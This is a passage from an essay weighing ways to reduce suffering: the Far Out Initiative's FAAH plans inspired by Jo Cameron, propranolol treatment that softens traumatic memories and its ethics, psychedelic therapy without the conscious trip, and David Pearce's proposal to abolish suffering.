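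The company wanted to silence FAAH and FAAH-OUT in adults using minicircles, small rings of DNA that work inside cells for a few months and then break down. Wealthy customers would pay for treatment at a clinic on the Caribbean island of Roatán, and their money would help fund treatment for people in severe pain. The company also planned to breed gene-edited farm animals that would suffer less.

The human project soon ran into trouble because minicircles do not enter cells efficiently and would have difficulty reaching the brain. In April 2024, the company paused its work on them and proposed to collect genetic data from other people who seemed unusually resistant to suffering. This was sensible, since the whole plan had depended on one woman.

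In May 2026, the company announced that it had abandoned the original plan. Besides the problems with minicircles and the people in UK Biobank, it cited a Pfizer drug that blocks FAAH. The drug raised anandamide about tenfold, far more than the 70% increase in Cameron's blood, but did not relieve arthritis pain. Extra anandamide alone therefore probably doesn't explain why Cameron feels so little pain. The result is less informative about anxiety because the trial was designed to test pain relief. Other FAAH drugs have not reached patients either. In a 2016 trial of another FAAH drug, one volunteer died and five others went to hospital, though researchers later concluded that the drug had caused the harm by acting on targets other than FAAH.

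The company's other reason was that Cameron had her genes from conception, so they influenced how her brain developed. It now thinks that changing an adult's chemistry can't recreate the result. If so, the widow could not acquire Cameron's temperament at forty, and someone would have to make the choice before birth, as in Pearce's proposal to choose embryos for mood. The company's explanation is plausible, but one failed drug doesn't show that adult treatment is impossible.

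When Astral Codex Ten's readers discussed the original plan, one with an agonizing shoulder said that without the pain he would forget the injury and make it worse. Supporters replied that the plan aimed to reduce suffering while keeping useful responses, and that Cameron showed this was possible. Another reader suspected that Cameron was mistaken or lying. That is hard to believe about her pain, because doctors pinched her and tested her with heat, and she repeatedly managed without strong painkillers after surgery. She could more easily be mistaken about her lifelong lack of anxiety, because the evidence for it is largely her own report.

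The company still describes Cameron too favorably. It says she had none of the self-injury seen in other people who can't feel pain, which is hard to reconcile with her burns and scars. The Far Out Initiative's *Valence Engineering* even calls her case an "empirical refutation" of the idea that chronic suffering is the human condition. Her case may show that one person can live without chronic suffering, but it doesn't show that most people could, or that they could do so as safely.

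The company now proposes to use focused ultrasound to change activity in four brain regions that it associates with feelings such as defeat, lasting anxiety and the emotional part of pain. It would begin with reversible changes to find out which regions matter, and it admits its choice may be partly wrong. In May 2026, it had a core team of four and was seeking $100,000, mainly to keep its founder working, recruit scientists and raise more money.

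The new plan would reduce constant anxiety while preserving people's responses to real threats. This is a better goal than removing fear altogether, but people can't always tell in advance which threats are real. A woman who lies awake worrying about a lump in her breast may later learn that it is harmless, but her worry was still useful if it made her see a doctor.

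## Weakening the emotional force of painful memories

The Far Out Initiative wants to change how people react to everything, but a narrower treatment would change how a single memory feels. Researchers have tried this with propranolol, an old heart and blood-pressure drug that blocks some of the effects of adrenaline. If it works, the widow would still remember her husband's death, but remembering it would hurt less.

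### How recalling a memory can change it

Adrenaline and other stress hormones help the brain store emotional events more firmly than dull ones, so researchers first gave propranolol around the time of the event. *Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report by the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US president, describes a study in which Larry Cahill and his colleagues showed people slides with either a dull story or a tragic one. People who took propranolol beforehand found the tragic story extremely sad at the time. Two weeks later, they remembered it no better than the dull one and in much less detail than people who had taken a placebo, so the drug seems to have made them forget some of the facts.

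Few people can get to a doctor that quickly after a disaster, but a process called reconsolidation might allow treatment years later. *From neuroscience to evidence based psychological treatments* explains that recalling a stored memory can make it unstable, and that the brain then takes a few hours to store it again. A drug that interferes with this process could weaken the memory. Exposure therapy, the usual treatment for fears, relies instead on fear extinction, which leaves the old fear memory in place. A man who has lost his fear of dogs may therefore become afraid again when he is stressed or meets a dog somewhere unfamiliar.

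Recalling a memory makes it unstable only if what happens differs from what the person expects, according to *Paris MEM*, the plan for a trial of the treatment in France after the terrorist attacks of 2015–16. For example, a picture that used to come with an electric shock might appear without one.

*Impact of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Management Through Reconsolidation Therapy on Fibromyalgia Syndrome* (2026) describes how therapists use the method with patients:

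1. The patient takes propranolol, 1 milligram per kilogram of ideal body weight, about 75 minutes before she recalls the event.
2. In the first session, she writes one or two pages about the event, concentrating on its worst moment. She uses the first person and the present tense and includes at least five bodily sensations.
3. She reads the account aloud to a therapist.
4. She comes back once a week, takes the drug and reads the account again, adding any distressing details that have come back to her. She has six sessions, each lasting 10 to 25 minutes.
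5. The therapist measures her symptoms after each session.

Researchers also need to test patients after the drug has worn off. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the memory has changed or the patient is only temporarily calmer.

### Experiments on learned fear

Kindt, Soeter and Vervliet (2009), in *Beyond extinction*, tested the idea on healthy volunteers. On the first day, the volunteers learned to fear a picture that came with electric shocks. On the second, some took propranolol and then saw the picture again. On the third, the researchers measured how strongly the volunteers startled at a loud noise while looking at the picture, since frightened people startle more. Those who had taken propranolol before seeing the picture again no longer startled more with this picture than with a harmless one, and their fear did not return after further shocks. Propranolol without this reminder did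 not have the same effect, so the drug seemed to act on the recalled memory.

The volunteers still knew about the threat. *Is Reconsolidation a General Property of Memory?* notes that propranolol can remove the startle response without changing how strongly people expect a shock. Elizabeth Phelps and her colleagues found something similar without a drug. They reminded people of a coloured square that had come with shocks, then began showing it without shocks ten minutes later. The participants stopped reacting to the square but all remembered that it had once signalled shocks, as Phelps told the British Psychological Society.

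This is the separation the widow's doctor needs, but later experiments have often failed to reproduce the drug's effect. *Noradrenergic Blockade of Memory Reconsolidation* (Bos, Beckers and Kindt, 2014) found that the drug did not reduce fear in a study of 44 people. *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation* (Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to repeat an earlier success, in which a reminder with exactly one surprise had made the memory unstable. It found no effect either, though it cautions that this result is hard to interpret. Both studies came from Kindt's laboratory, which reported the original effect, so inexperience with the method is unlikely to explain the failures.

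Another failure shows how easily researchers could mistake something else for erasure. In *Modification of Fear Memory by Pharmacological and Behavioural Interventions during Reconsolidation* (2016), participants learned to fear two signals, and the researchers later reminded them of only one. Afterwards, participants feared that signal less than the other, as the theory predicts. But the placebo group's results showed that their fear of the reminded signal had not gone away, and that they had instead reacted more strongly to the other one.

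Even when propranolol reduces fear, it may not have erased the memory. Chalkia, Weermeijer and colleagues (2019), in *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression*, point to animal experiments in which stronger drugs seemed to destroy a memory, but another dose before the test brought it back. The animals may have stored the memory in a form they could retrieve only while drugged. If propranolol worked the same way, a patient's old fear might return if she later took the drug for her blood pressure.

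Other studies have succeeded. *Propranolol-induced inhibition of unconditioned stimulus-reactivated fear memory prevents the return of fear* (2020) reports less fear in volunteers who took the drug before a reminder of the shock itself, although each group had only 14 to 16 people. Defenders of the theory may be right that the reminders in the failed studies did not make the memories unstable, but without a reliable way to check this beforehand, they could explain away almost any failure.

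### Trials with traumatized patients

The New Republic's *The Cure For Fear* describes a patient of Kindt's who had lived for years with the memory of what a man did in a bedroom in Johannesburg. The morning after drug treatment, she could still picture his dirty cap, oversized jeans and cheap plastic shoes, but for the first time she could think about that day without anxiety or panic. Her case alone can't show that the drug was responsible, because she might have felt better after any treatment she believed in.

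Alain Brunet and his colleagues tested this in 2018 with 60 adults who had long-standing post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which people keep reliving a terrible event and avoid reminders of it. Once a week for six weeks, patients took propranolol or a placebo 90 minutes before recalling the event. Neither they nor the researchers were supposed to know which they had taken. On clinicians' ratings, symptoms fell by 1.76 standard deviations with propranolol and 1.25 with the placebo. The difference was much larger on patients' own ratings, which fell by 2.74 with propranolol and 0.55 with the placebo. NEJM Journal Watch reports improvements of 38% with propranolol and 24% with the placebo, and says patients largely kept their gains at 26 weeks.

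These are impressive results, but only 15 patients in each group completed the whole treatment. Propranolol also slows the heart, so some patients may have guessed what they had taken, which could have affected their ratings. And the placebo group improved more than half as much as the propranolol group, at least by the clinicians' ratings. Writing about the event and reading the account aloud may have helped, or the patients may have improved with time and attention.

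A later trial by Roullet and colleagues used the same doses with 66 patients. *Pharmacological memory modulation to augment trauma-focused psychotherapy for PTSD* reports no significant difference between propranolol and placebo a week after treatment. Roullet's patients recalled their trauma for only 3 to 10 minutes, compared with 10 to 20 in Brunet's trial. The different results might be due to this shorter recall, or to chance, because the trials were small.

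More recent work hasn't settled the matter. A 2025 review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of propranolol in the prevention and treatment of post-traumatic stress disorder*, includes a trial in Nepal that compared six weeks of the treatment with 26 weeks of paroxetine, a common antidepressant. Both groups improved and were still better at 26 weeks. But nobody took a placebo, so we can't tell how much either drug contributed. For fears and phobias, *Perioperative Propranolol Against Dental Anxiety* (2022) found propranolol no better than a placebo when people took it around the time of dental treatment.

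A 2025 study of people who fear spiders, *Re-encountering the phobic cue within days after a reconsolidation intervention is crucial to observe a lasting fear reduction in spider phobia*, suggests that patients may also have to encounter a spider soon after treatment for their fear to stay reduced. If painful memories work the same way, the Johannesburg patient might have needed to think about that bedroom again within days for the relief to last.

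### The objections of the President's Council

The President's Council on Bioethics accepted that the treatment could be a great boon to people with crippling memories, but thought that wide use would do moral harm even if the treatment worked perfectly. Its main argument was that people judge how bad an event was partly by how they feel when they remember it. It imagined a man who sees a murder and immediately takes propranolol so that the memory won't haunt him. Later, he remembers the facts of the killing but feels no particular emotion, so he misjudges what they mean and says, "Yes, I was there. But it wasn't so terrible."

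The Council also thought that survivors of an atrocity may have a duty to bear witness. It did not want to force Holocaust survivors to live with unbearable memories for everyone else's benefit, but it was troubled by the idea of all of them dulling those memories. It gave a more ordinary example too. People who remember losing someone they love can feel for others in the same position, so a widow who softened her memory might stop noticing other widows.

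Finally, the Council worried about the drug's effect on conscience. A criminal could take it after one crime and before the next. He might also be glad if his victim took it, because she would feel less wronged.

The trials of propranolol measured fear and symptoms of PTSD rather than moral judgement, so they do not answer these objections. Some indirect evidence comes from lorazepam, a drug that reduces anxiety. In *Negative emotionality downregulation affects moral choice but not moral judgement of harm*, 72 people in two experiments answered questions about dilemmas over whether to harm another person. Lorazepam affected their choices but not their judgements of harm. If softened memories had a similar effect, the Council's witness would still call the murder terrible, but he might act on that belief less reliably. However, lorazepam dampened the participants' feelings in general while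 they were answering, which is very different from softening one memory and waiting for the drug to wear off.

### Kolber's and Erler's replies

In *Therapeutic Forgetting*, Kolber (2006) argues that the Council's worries don't justify broad legal restrictions on such drugs. He points out that people already rewrite their memories without drugs, and that nobody thinks this makes them impostors. He also imagines a world called Dearth, whose inhabitants suffer less from traumatic memories than most humans do. Scientists there invent a pill that would make the inhabitants' memories as painful and persistent as ours. Most people would agree that nobody should be forced to take it. Kolber asks why, if the people of Dearth may refuse a pill to avoid painful memories, humans shouldn't be allowed to take one for the same reason.

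This is a good argument against banning the drug, but it doesn't show that Dearthlings miss nothing, and Kolber allows that the pill might give them richer lives. Jo Cameron, who went back to work the day after her first husband's funeral, may be the closest real example of a Dearthling. People can disagree about whether she missed something without wanting to make her grieve.

Kolber's reply about the murder witness is less convincing. He says that trauma seems less horrible after treatment partly because it has become less horrible, since much of the harm it does is to the people who live through it. That is true of the witness's own suffering, but treating the witness doesn't make the murder any less bad for the victim. Kolber is more convincing when he says that making a murder seem ordinary would be overmedication. A doctor could aim to reduce the witness's distress until he can sleep,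 and stop well before he feels nothing.

In discussing the duty to remember, Kolber distinguishes memories that other people need from memories that people keep as a tribute. If a bystander is the only person who saw a serial rapist's face, he should keep the memory until he has helped the police. The conflict between relieving his distress and preserving his evidence would mostly disappear if the treatment left his memory of the facts intact, as Phelps expects, although researchers have yet to confirm that for complicated real events. A memory kept as a tribute means more if the person could have given it up. Kolber quotes a mother who watched both her teenage sons die after a speeding patrol car hit their car. She wanted to keep every detail, for her own sake as well as for the trial. If an effective drug existed and she refused it, she would be remembering by choice.

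The philosopher Alexandre Erler (2011) rejects the Council's worries about identity too, but thinks editing memories can make a life inauthentic in other ways. *Memory-Modulation* retells his example of Elisabeth and Sonya, who were both bullied by their classmates. Years later, the classmates invite them to parties. Sonya goes happily, but Elisabeth wants an apology first. She envies Sonya, so she takes propranolol. Afterwards she still remembers what happened, but without pain or resentment, and she treats her classmates as if she had forgiven them, though they have never apologized.

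On one common account, people are authentic when they act on desires they wholeheartedly accept. Elisabeth sincerely wants to be carefree, so this account gives her little reason to worry. Erler thinks the account is incomplete, because editing a memory also threatens authenticity if it gives someone a false picture of her past or stops her from responding to past events in ways she has reason to. Elisabeth's picture of her past is accurate, but the drug has removed her resentment of the classmates who wronged her, which she still has reason to feel.

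Kolber's supporters could ask why nobody gives Sonya a pill to make her resentful. She has the same reason to resent the bullies as Elisabeth did, and if her calm is acceptable because she was born with it, Erler seems to favor whatever is natural. He could answer that Sonya's calm belongs to her own character, while Elisabeth's came from overriding hers. That answer works only if people have a true self that a drug can override. But even if they don't, Erler's account suggests it is useful to ask whether a patient still has a good reason to feel what the treatment would take away.

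### A careless driver and a blameless one

Two hypothetical drivers each hit and kill a child. One was reading a message on his phone when he hit a child on a crossing. The other was driving slowly and watching the road when a child ran out from between parked cars, too close for him to stop. A year later, both men have nightmares and panic whenever they hear brakes squeal, and each asks a doctor to make the memory less painful.

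Neither man would lose anything of moral value if the panic went away. Their fear is a learned response to squealing brakes, much like the fear of the picture that came with shocks, and not a judgement about what they did. Kindt's original results suggest that a doctor might remove the fear without affecting what they know.

The careless driver also feels remorse. Pugh and Maslen (2015), in *'Drugs That Make You Feel Bad'*, divide remorse into what a person thinks, feels and is motivated to do. If the memory stopped hurting, he would still think that he had killed a child by reading a message while driving. He might still lock his phone in the boot before every journey, but if guilt was his reminder, he might stop after a few months. The feeling would be gone, and if remorse has to hurt, as some philosophers believe, he would no longer be remorseful. Erler's question also counts against complete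 relief, because this man has an excellent reason to feel bad.

But he has no reason to feel as bad as possible. If he can't sleep or look at his own children, he may be too absorbed in his own misery to think much about the dead child's parents. With milder pain, he might be better able to write to them, tell the truth in court and accept his sentence. He would lose something important only if he could describe the child's death as calmly as he would a dented bumper.

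The blameless driver did nothing wrong, but he is likely to feel something a passer-by would not, because he killed the child. The philosopher Bernard Williams called this agent-regret and used a similar driver as an example. *Treating the innocent victims of trolleys and war* connects it with moral injury, a severe form of guilt and shame that affects 12% to 18% of returning US troops, many of whom did nothing wrong. Most people would be uneasy about a driver who felt no more than a passer-by. He might never think of writing to the parents, who might reasonably want him to.

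However, the blameless driver's pain can mislead him. If he feels guilty every night, he may come to believe, wrongly, that he was driving too fast. Softening the memory could then make his view of the accident more accurate, which is the opposite of what the Council feared for its murder witness. He also has less to learn from the pain, since he has no bad habit to correct. He would lose little if the doctor removed most of the guilt but left some sorrow, so he has a stronger claim to treatment than the careless driver.

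Researchers developed the propranolol treatment for fear. It may not affect guilt at all, or it may weaken guilt and sorrow together. It also couldn't weaken only the guilt that was undeserved. The doctor and patient would have to talk about what happened to work out whether the guilt was deserved before deciding how far to take the treatment.

### Learning first and softening afterwards

Right after an accident, a driver may not know whether he was careless. He may need to hear from witnesses, or check when he opened the message on his phone. If he took an effective drug in the ambulance, he might never feel uneasy enough to find out. The Council raised the same problem for painful events in general, and it fits Brady's point that people often find meaning in suffering only later. This is a strong objection to treating everyone within hours of a disaster, but a much weaker one to a treatment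 that works years later, when the careless driver has admitted what he did and the widow has begun to notice other widows.

So there is a good case for learning from a painful memory before softening it, especially for someone who may be at fault. But this can't be a strict rule, because pain can also discourage people from learning, as Glück noted. The Council quotes the psychologist Daniel Schacter, who feared that these drugs might help people put off confronting a trauma but accepted that they might also make it easier to face. Kolber imagines someone who takes ten years to come to terms with an event when he could have done it in two with a drug. It would be odd to deny him the drug because he hadn't finished learning.

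The PTSD treatment in Brunet's trial combines confronting a memory with softening it. Patients take a pill but still remember the event. They describe its worst moment in detail and read the description aloud week after week, which is more confrontation than many people manage on their own. Patients who did this with a placebo also improved. Nobody has tested whether softening a memory early or late leaves people wiser, so the best timing is a matter of judgement.

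Softening a painful memory, even late, may take something from people, because they go on finding new meaning in old events. A woman widowed at 40 may understand her marriage differently at 60. She can still do that if she keeps the facts, and she will know that losing her husband was terrible. *Memory Modification and Authenticity* argues that deleting facts could do much more damage, since she might no longer understand how she came to live as she does. Even with the facts, she may find it harder to recall what the grief was like. The pages she wrote for her therapist would help, because they record in the present tense what her body felt at the worst moment. She would probably learn more from them than a stranger could, though less than she could from the memory before treatment. If she later wanted the old pain back, her doctor might have no way to restore it, whereas an upload could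 keep a copy of the original memory.

A more basic problem for the widow's doctor is that nearly all this evidence concerns fear. She misses her husband but isn't afraid of his death, so her doctor can't learn from experiments with pictures and electric shocks whether propranolol would make missing him hurt less.

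## Psychedelic therapy with and without the difficult experience

Psychedelics are drugs, such as the psilocybin in some mushrooms, that change how people see, feel and think for several hours. Depressed patients often feel better for weeks after taking one under supervision, and many people who use psychedelics credit the experience itself, even when it was terrifying. Some researchers now want to keep the benefit and remove the experience. Few other treatments test the widow's offer so directly. Propranolol can at best soften a memory after someone has suffered, but a psychedelic that caused no experience would cause no suffering in the first place.

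The search also has practical motives. *Disentangling the acute subjective effects of classic psychedelics* (2024) mentions that sessions take a lot of staff time and are too risky for some patients. Fear is common even in the laboratory. *Ethical Issues Regarding Nonsubjective Psychedelics as Standard of Care* cites two studies of people who had never taken a psychedelic. In one, 31% rated their fear as strong or extreme, and in the other, 39% reported fear or something like it.

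The benefit may not last long. *Psychedelic therapy without durable effects* (2026) reviews controlled studies from 1965 to 1977, mostly of patients with chronic mental illness, and finds that the patients improved only briefly. It describes the results of recent depression trials as an "afterglow" of weeks or months, which therapists can use to help patients make more lasting changes.

### A survey of bad trips

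Carbonaro, Bradstreet and colleagues (2016), in *Survey study of challenging experiences after ingesting psilocybin mushrooms*, asked people online about their worst experience on the mushrooms. Of the 1,993 who completed the survey, 39% ranked it among the five most difficult experiences of their lives. About 91% had tried to make it stop, for instance by calming their minds or going somewhere else, with only modest success. So most respondents had probably suffered in the sense used here.

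Even so, 84% said they had benefited from the difficult parts. About three-quarters said the experience had increased their well-being or life satisfaction, while 8% said it had reduced it. Nearly half said they would go through the whole experience again, including the worst parts.

People who found the experience more difficult reported slightly larger gains in well-being, but people whose difficulties lasted longer reported smaller ones. Difficulty and duration together explained only about 6% of the variation in well-being, compared with 20% of the variation in how meaningful people found the experience. A hard trip was therefore a better predictor of finding the experience meaningful than of being better off. Carbonaro and colleagues suggest that anyone helping a person through a bad trip should try to shorten it rather than make its worst moment milder. That advice is reasonable, but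 the difficulty itself may not have caused the gains. Larger doses tended to make the experience harder, and they could also have increased its benefits.

During the experience, 11% of respondents put themselves or others in physical danger, and 2.7% got help at a hospital. Of the 1,339 people whose trip was at least a year earlier, 24% had suffered from fear, depression or similar symptoms for a week or longer and blamed the trip, and 7.6% had sought treatment. Three respondents described lasting psychotic symptoms that began with the trip, and three described suicide attempts connected with it. Six, however, said that the suicidal thoughts they had before the trip went away.

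These figures exaggerate the danger of a single dose, because respondents had typically taken psilocybin several times and were describing their worst experience. Only 2.7% had been with a sober, trusted guide experienced in such sessions. At Johns Hopkins University, where the researchers worked, about 250 screened volunteers had taken high doses in more than 380 sessions, and none was physically hurt.

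The survey probably exaggerates the benefits too. The researchers advertised on websites for people interested in hallucinogens, and anyone put off drugs for life by a bad trip would be unlikely to visit those sites. Another 2,691 people started the survey but didn't finish it. Those who finished were recalling an experience from an average of six and a half years earlier, so the 84% figure reflects perceived rather than measured growth.

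*Naturalistic psilocybin use is associated with persisting improvements in mental health* comes closer to measuring growth, because participants answered questions both before and after taking psilocybin. On average, they became less anxious and depressed, and their thinking became more flexible. But of the 2,833 people who answered all the questions beforehand, only 657 were still answering two to three months afterwards. People who felt no better may have been more likely to drop out.

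Studies of whether difficult psychedelic experiences are themselves helpful have given mixed results. *A prospective ecological momentary assessment study of an ayahuasca retreat* describes two by Weiss and colleagues. In one, people who had more intense negative experiences during ceremonies with ayahuasca, a psychedelic drink, later showed larger falls in neuroticism, the tendency to experience negative emotions. The other, a six-week randomized trial, found no significant evidence that difficult experiences explained how psychedelics affected depression.

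### Yaden and Griffiths against Olson

David Yaden and Roland Griffiths, who also worked on the mushroom survey, hold that a psychedelic's full benefit depends on its subjective effects, which are what the person sees, feels and thinks while the drug is active. The chemist David Olson holds that these effects may not be necessary. *Virtual reality and psychedelics* (2025) explains that Yaden's side credits profound experiences, especially spiritual ones, while Olson's side credits neuroplasticity, the brain's capacity to change its connections, which the drug increases by binding to receptors.

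Yaden and Griffiths can point out that people who have stronger experiences tend to improve more. *Deconstructing the trip treatment* (2025) cites an estimate that subjective effects such as awe, insight and a sense of unity predict about 24% of the variation in how much patients benefit from psilocybin. For ketamine, an anaesthetic that can make people feel as if they have left their bodies, the figure is 5–10%.

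Olson's side replies that correlation doesn't establish cause. If more of the drug reaches one patient's brain, she may have both a stronger experience and a greater change in her brain's connections, even if the experience contributes nothing. However, a low percentage wouldn't prove Olson right either. Fire needs oxygen, but oxygen doesn't explain why one house fire is bigger than another, because every house has plenty of it. Similarly, every patient in a trial might have had enough of an experience to benefit, and the differences between them might then have other causes.

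Yaden and Griffiths could also be right that the experience is necessary even if suffering is not. Awe and a sense of unity are often pleasant, and researchers who measure mystical experience count a positive mood as part of it. Carbonaro and colleagues state that patients can do well in psychedelic therapy without a difficult experience. If so, a designer might have to keep the experience but could try to remove the terror.

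### Ketamine during surgery

The most direct way to remove the experience is to give the drug to someone who is unconscious. Theresa Lii, Boris Heifets and their colleagues at Stanford did this in 2023 with ketamine, which often relieves depression within a day. They recruited 40 people with moderate to severe depression who were due for routine surgery, and gave each ketamine or a placebo under general anaesthesia. Neither the patients nor the researchers knew who had received which until two weeks later.

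Bai (2023) reports for Stanford Medicine that average depression scores had fallen by half in both groups a day after surgery and stayed at about that level for two weeks. Heifets was surprised that some of the patients who told him "My life is changed" had received the placebo.

This result supports neither side of the dispute. Olson's supporters might have hoped that ketamine would outperform the placebo in patients who experienced nothing, but it didn't. Yet patients on the placebo improved as much as people usually do on ketamine, without the drug or its effects on consciousness, so the experience can't have been necessary for them. Their improvement also left little room for ketamine to do better, and with only 40 patients, the trial could easily have missed a moderate advantage for the drug.

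The researchers thought that surgery and anaesthesia were unlikely to explain the improvement, because other studies have found that depression usually stays the same or gets worse after an operation. They suspected expectancy, meaning that patients improved partly because they expected to. At the last visit, patients' guesses about their treatment were unrelated to what they had received, but those who had improved more were more likely to guess ketamine. This is weaker evidence for expectancy than it seems, because a patient who had felt wonderful for two weeks would naturally conclude that she had been given ketamine, whatever she had expected beforehand. Asking patients before surgery how much they expected to improve would have been more informative.

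Expectancy is also a problem in trials with conscious patients, because most people can tell whether they have taken a hallucinogen. In *Serial Ketamine Infusions as Adjunctive Therapy to Inpatient Care for Depression* (2025), hospital patients received repeated infusions of either ketamine or midazolam, a sedative used as the comparison. Ketamine's advantage was small and not significant. It may have come from expectancy, since the staff who rated the patients could tell the treatments apart from the start, and the patients increasingly could too.

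A larger trial supports Olson. According to *The role of ketamine and its enantiomer in managing depression and pain*, Liu and colleagues gave 303 breast cancer patients with mild to moderate depression a low dose of ketamine, the closely related esketamine, or salt water as they went under anaesthesia for surgery. Patients given either drug were less depressed than those given salt water for up to a month, but not at three months. If this result is right, these drugs can improve mood in people who are unconscious for most or all of the drugs' effects. But ketamine is also a painkiller, and some of the patients may have been less depressed because they had less pain after the operation.

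### Psilocybin with midazolam

Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison are trying to remove the memory of the experience instead. They give psilocybin with midazolam, which can stop people from forming new memories while they are awake. In a pilot study, they looked for a dose that would let volunteers have the psychedelic experience but forget it afterwards. They planned to enroll eight healthy volunteers, according to PlainTrial's *Pilot RECAP Study in Healthy Volunteers*.

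Midazolam did not seem to block the experience. In *Electrophysiological effects of psilocybin co-administered with midazolam*, the volunteers' brain activity changed over the hours after the dose, and some of these changes varied with how altered their consciousness was. However, *Psychedelics and autobiographical memory* reports that blocking the memory of the experience may have weakened psilocybin's lasting benefits.

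That would be bad news for the widow's doctor, but the evidence is very weak. The pilot was tiny, everyone knew which drugs they were taking, and the volunteers were healthy, so it couldn't test whether the treatment relieves depression. Midazolam might also interfere directly with the brain changes that Olson considers important. If so, midazolam would cause both the forgetting and the loss of benefit, rather than the forgetting causing the loss.

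Even if this method preserved every benefit, it would not spare anyone the suffering. A patient who spent two hours convinced she was dying would still have been terrified the whole time, even though she could not remember it the next day. Most people would probably rather forget the terror than remember it, but a designer who wanted to prevent suffering would have achieved very little.

The Wisconsin researchers are recruiting people whose emotional well-being has declined slightly for a larger study. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The RECAP2 Study*, participants receive either 25 milligrams or 1 milligram of psilocybin, along with either midazolam or salt water. If midazolam reduces the benefit of the larger dose, the reason may be that participants forget the experience. The researchers also scan participants' brains and stimulate them magnetically, which could help show whether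 midazolam interferes with brain changes as well as memory. Tundra Space's *Role of Experience, Conscious Awareness, and Plasticity in Psilocybin's Behavioral Effects* gives a target of 60 participants and a completion date of December 2027.

### Compounds without hallucinations

A drug that relieved depression without causing a trip would make anaesthetics and sedatives unnecessary. *Disentangling the acute subjective effects of classic psychedelics* describes compounds that promote changes in the brain's connections, cause no hallucinations and work in preclinical models, the tests that come before trials in people. These results support Olson's idea, but they can't settle the dispute. Mice can't describe a trip, so researchers usually watch for a head twitch that hallucinogens cause in them. A compound that causes no twitch could still feel strange to a person, and one that helps mice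 cope with stress may not help a patient who has been depressed for ten years.

Such compounds would also reduce the problem of expectancy because, as *Next-Generation Psychedelic Drug Development* (2026) points out, patients could no longer tell from a dramatic experience that they had taken the real drug. But if one of these compounds succeeded, that would show only that one drug can work without a trip. Psilocybin might still work partly through the experience, since two treatments can relieve the same condition in different ways, as a painkiller and sleep can for a headache.

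Researchers could also provide the experience without the drug. *Virtual reality and psychedelics* proposes using virtual reality to imitate a psychedelic session, and says that nobody had tested whether such an experience alone helps people with depression or alcohol problems. A headset is unlikely to reproduce the conviction that one has died or become part of the universe, so a failure would be hard to interpret. If the simulation did help, that would be strong evidence that experiences can help without psychedelics.

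### Relief from depression and insight

All these experiments concern mood or well-being, but people who value a difficult trip often say they learned something from it. A man might realize during a frightening session that he has avoided his brother for years out of envy, and call him the next day. A drug given to him while he was unconscious might lift his depression just as well and give him more energy for other people, but it's hard to see how he would learn about the envy from it.

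His realization could also be wrong. Perhaps he avoids his brother because his brother treats him badly. *Psychedelics and autobiographical memory* notes that people seem to recall what happened under psychedelics less well than usual, though it may feel more familiar to them. So a person could be sure he had learned something important without accurately remembering what it was. To find out whether he had become wiser, researchers would need to test his judgement and not just rely on his own report of an insight.

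So Olson could be right about depression while Yaden and Griffiths were right about insight. If neuroplasticity relieves depression, patients can do without the experience, because it isn't what causes the relief. Insight depends more closely on the experience, because the man has to think about his brother at some point. But it isn't obvious that he has to be terrified or take a drug. A patient whose depression had lifted might reach the same conclusion in an ordinary conversation with a therapist.

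### The trial that would settle it

*The Causal Role of Consciousness in Psychedelic Therapy for Treatment-Resistant Depression* (2025) proposes an experiment to test whether patients need a conscious experience to benefit. If they recovered without one, doctors would have a reason to develop drugs that cause no trip. Otherwise, it would make sense to put more effort into preparing patients for the experience and helping them understand it.

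The best trial would randomly assign depressed patients to receive psilocybin or a placebo, either awake or under anaesthesia. Researchers would ask everyone beforehand how much they expected to improve, and follow them for at least a year, since an afterglow can fade. If psilocybin beat the placebo by as much in unconscious patients as in conscious ones, the experience would not be necessary for relief. If it helped only conscious patients, Yaden and Griffiths would probably be right, although researchers would have to repeat the trial with a different anaesthetic in case the first had interfered with psilocybin.

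The same trial could test for insight if the researchers added a measure of wisdom. Before treatment and a year later, patients could discuss a problem like that of Dawn and the headstone, and raters who did not know which treatment each patient had received could score the answers. Patients could also discuss a conflict in their own lives, where good judgement is harder.

This would still not show whether the difficult part matters, because anaesthesia removes the awe along with the terror. Researchers would need a second trial in which everyone took psilocybin awake. Frightening patients on purpose would be wrong, but the researchers could give every patient a trained guide and give half of them extra help as soon as they became afraid. In the mushroom survey, people with a guide had shorter difficulties but not significantly milder ones, so the researchers would first have to check that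 the extra help reduced the fear. If the patients who were less afraid became just as wise, a designer could remove the terror and keep the rest of the experience. If they learned less, that would be the best evidence yet that people learn something from fear, and the designer would need to know how much fear was enough.

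## David Pearce's proposal to replace all suffering with degrees of well-being

Psychedelic researchers want to know how much of a bad experience a patient needs, but the British philosopher David Pearce thinks people will eventually need no bad experiences of any kind. In his online manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce (1995) proposed using genetic engineering and nanotechnology to end suffering in every creature that can feel. He later added replies to more than thirty objections.

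The proposal covers more than suffering as defined here. In an interview, *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, Pearce and Raal (2025) discuss abolishing all experience below hedonic zero, which would include mild boredom and slight regret as well as agony. Dips in well-being would serve the purpose that pain serves now. A woman who touched a hot pan would feel less good than a moment earlier and would pull her hand away to feel better again. In one version of the plan, the nerves that signal injury would connect to brain cells that produce slightly less pleasure than their neighbours. A child could then learn to avoid injury just by seeking whatever felt best.

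People with pain asymbolia also report nothing unpleasant when they are hurt, but many of them ignore danger. The people Pearce envisions should be better at avoiding it, because an injury would reduce their pleasure and they would want to regain it.

### Why Pearce rejects constant pleasure

Critics often assume that Pearce wants everyone to live in permanent ecstasy. Rats that can stimulate their own reward system by pressing a lever will do so for days, choosing it over food and sleep. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes a similar human case from 1986. A middle-aged American woman could control the current to an electrode in her thalamus, which was there to relieve chronic pain, and she found the stimulation erotic. Over two years she lost interest in her husband and children, neglected to wash, and spent whole days pressing the button, until she had an open sore on her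 finger.

Pearce would allow people to choose a life of unvarying pleasure in the distant future, but he doesn't recommend it. He points out that someone living that way would have no reason to do anything, learn anything or look after a child. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, an interview that shares the manifesto's title, Pearce and Joy (2025) discuss people who are "innately but not uniformly happy". These people would keep their values, relationships and preferences, but feel much better while pursuing them. Pearce's living model is Jo Cameron, and he wants researchers to study people like her for hidden disadvantages.

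### Adding the same amount to every experience

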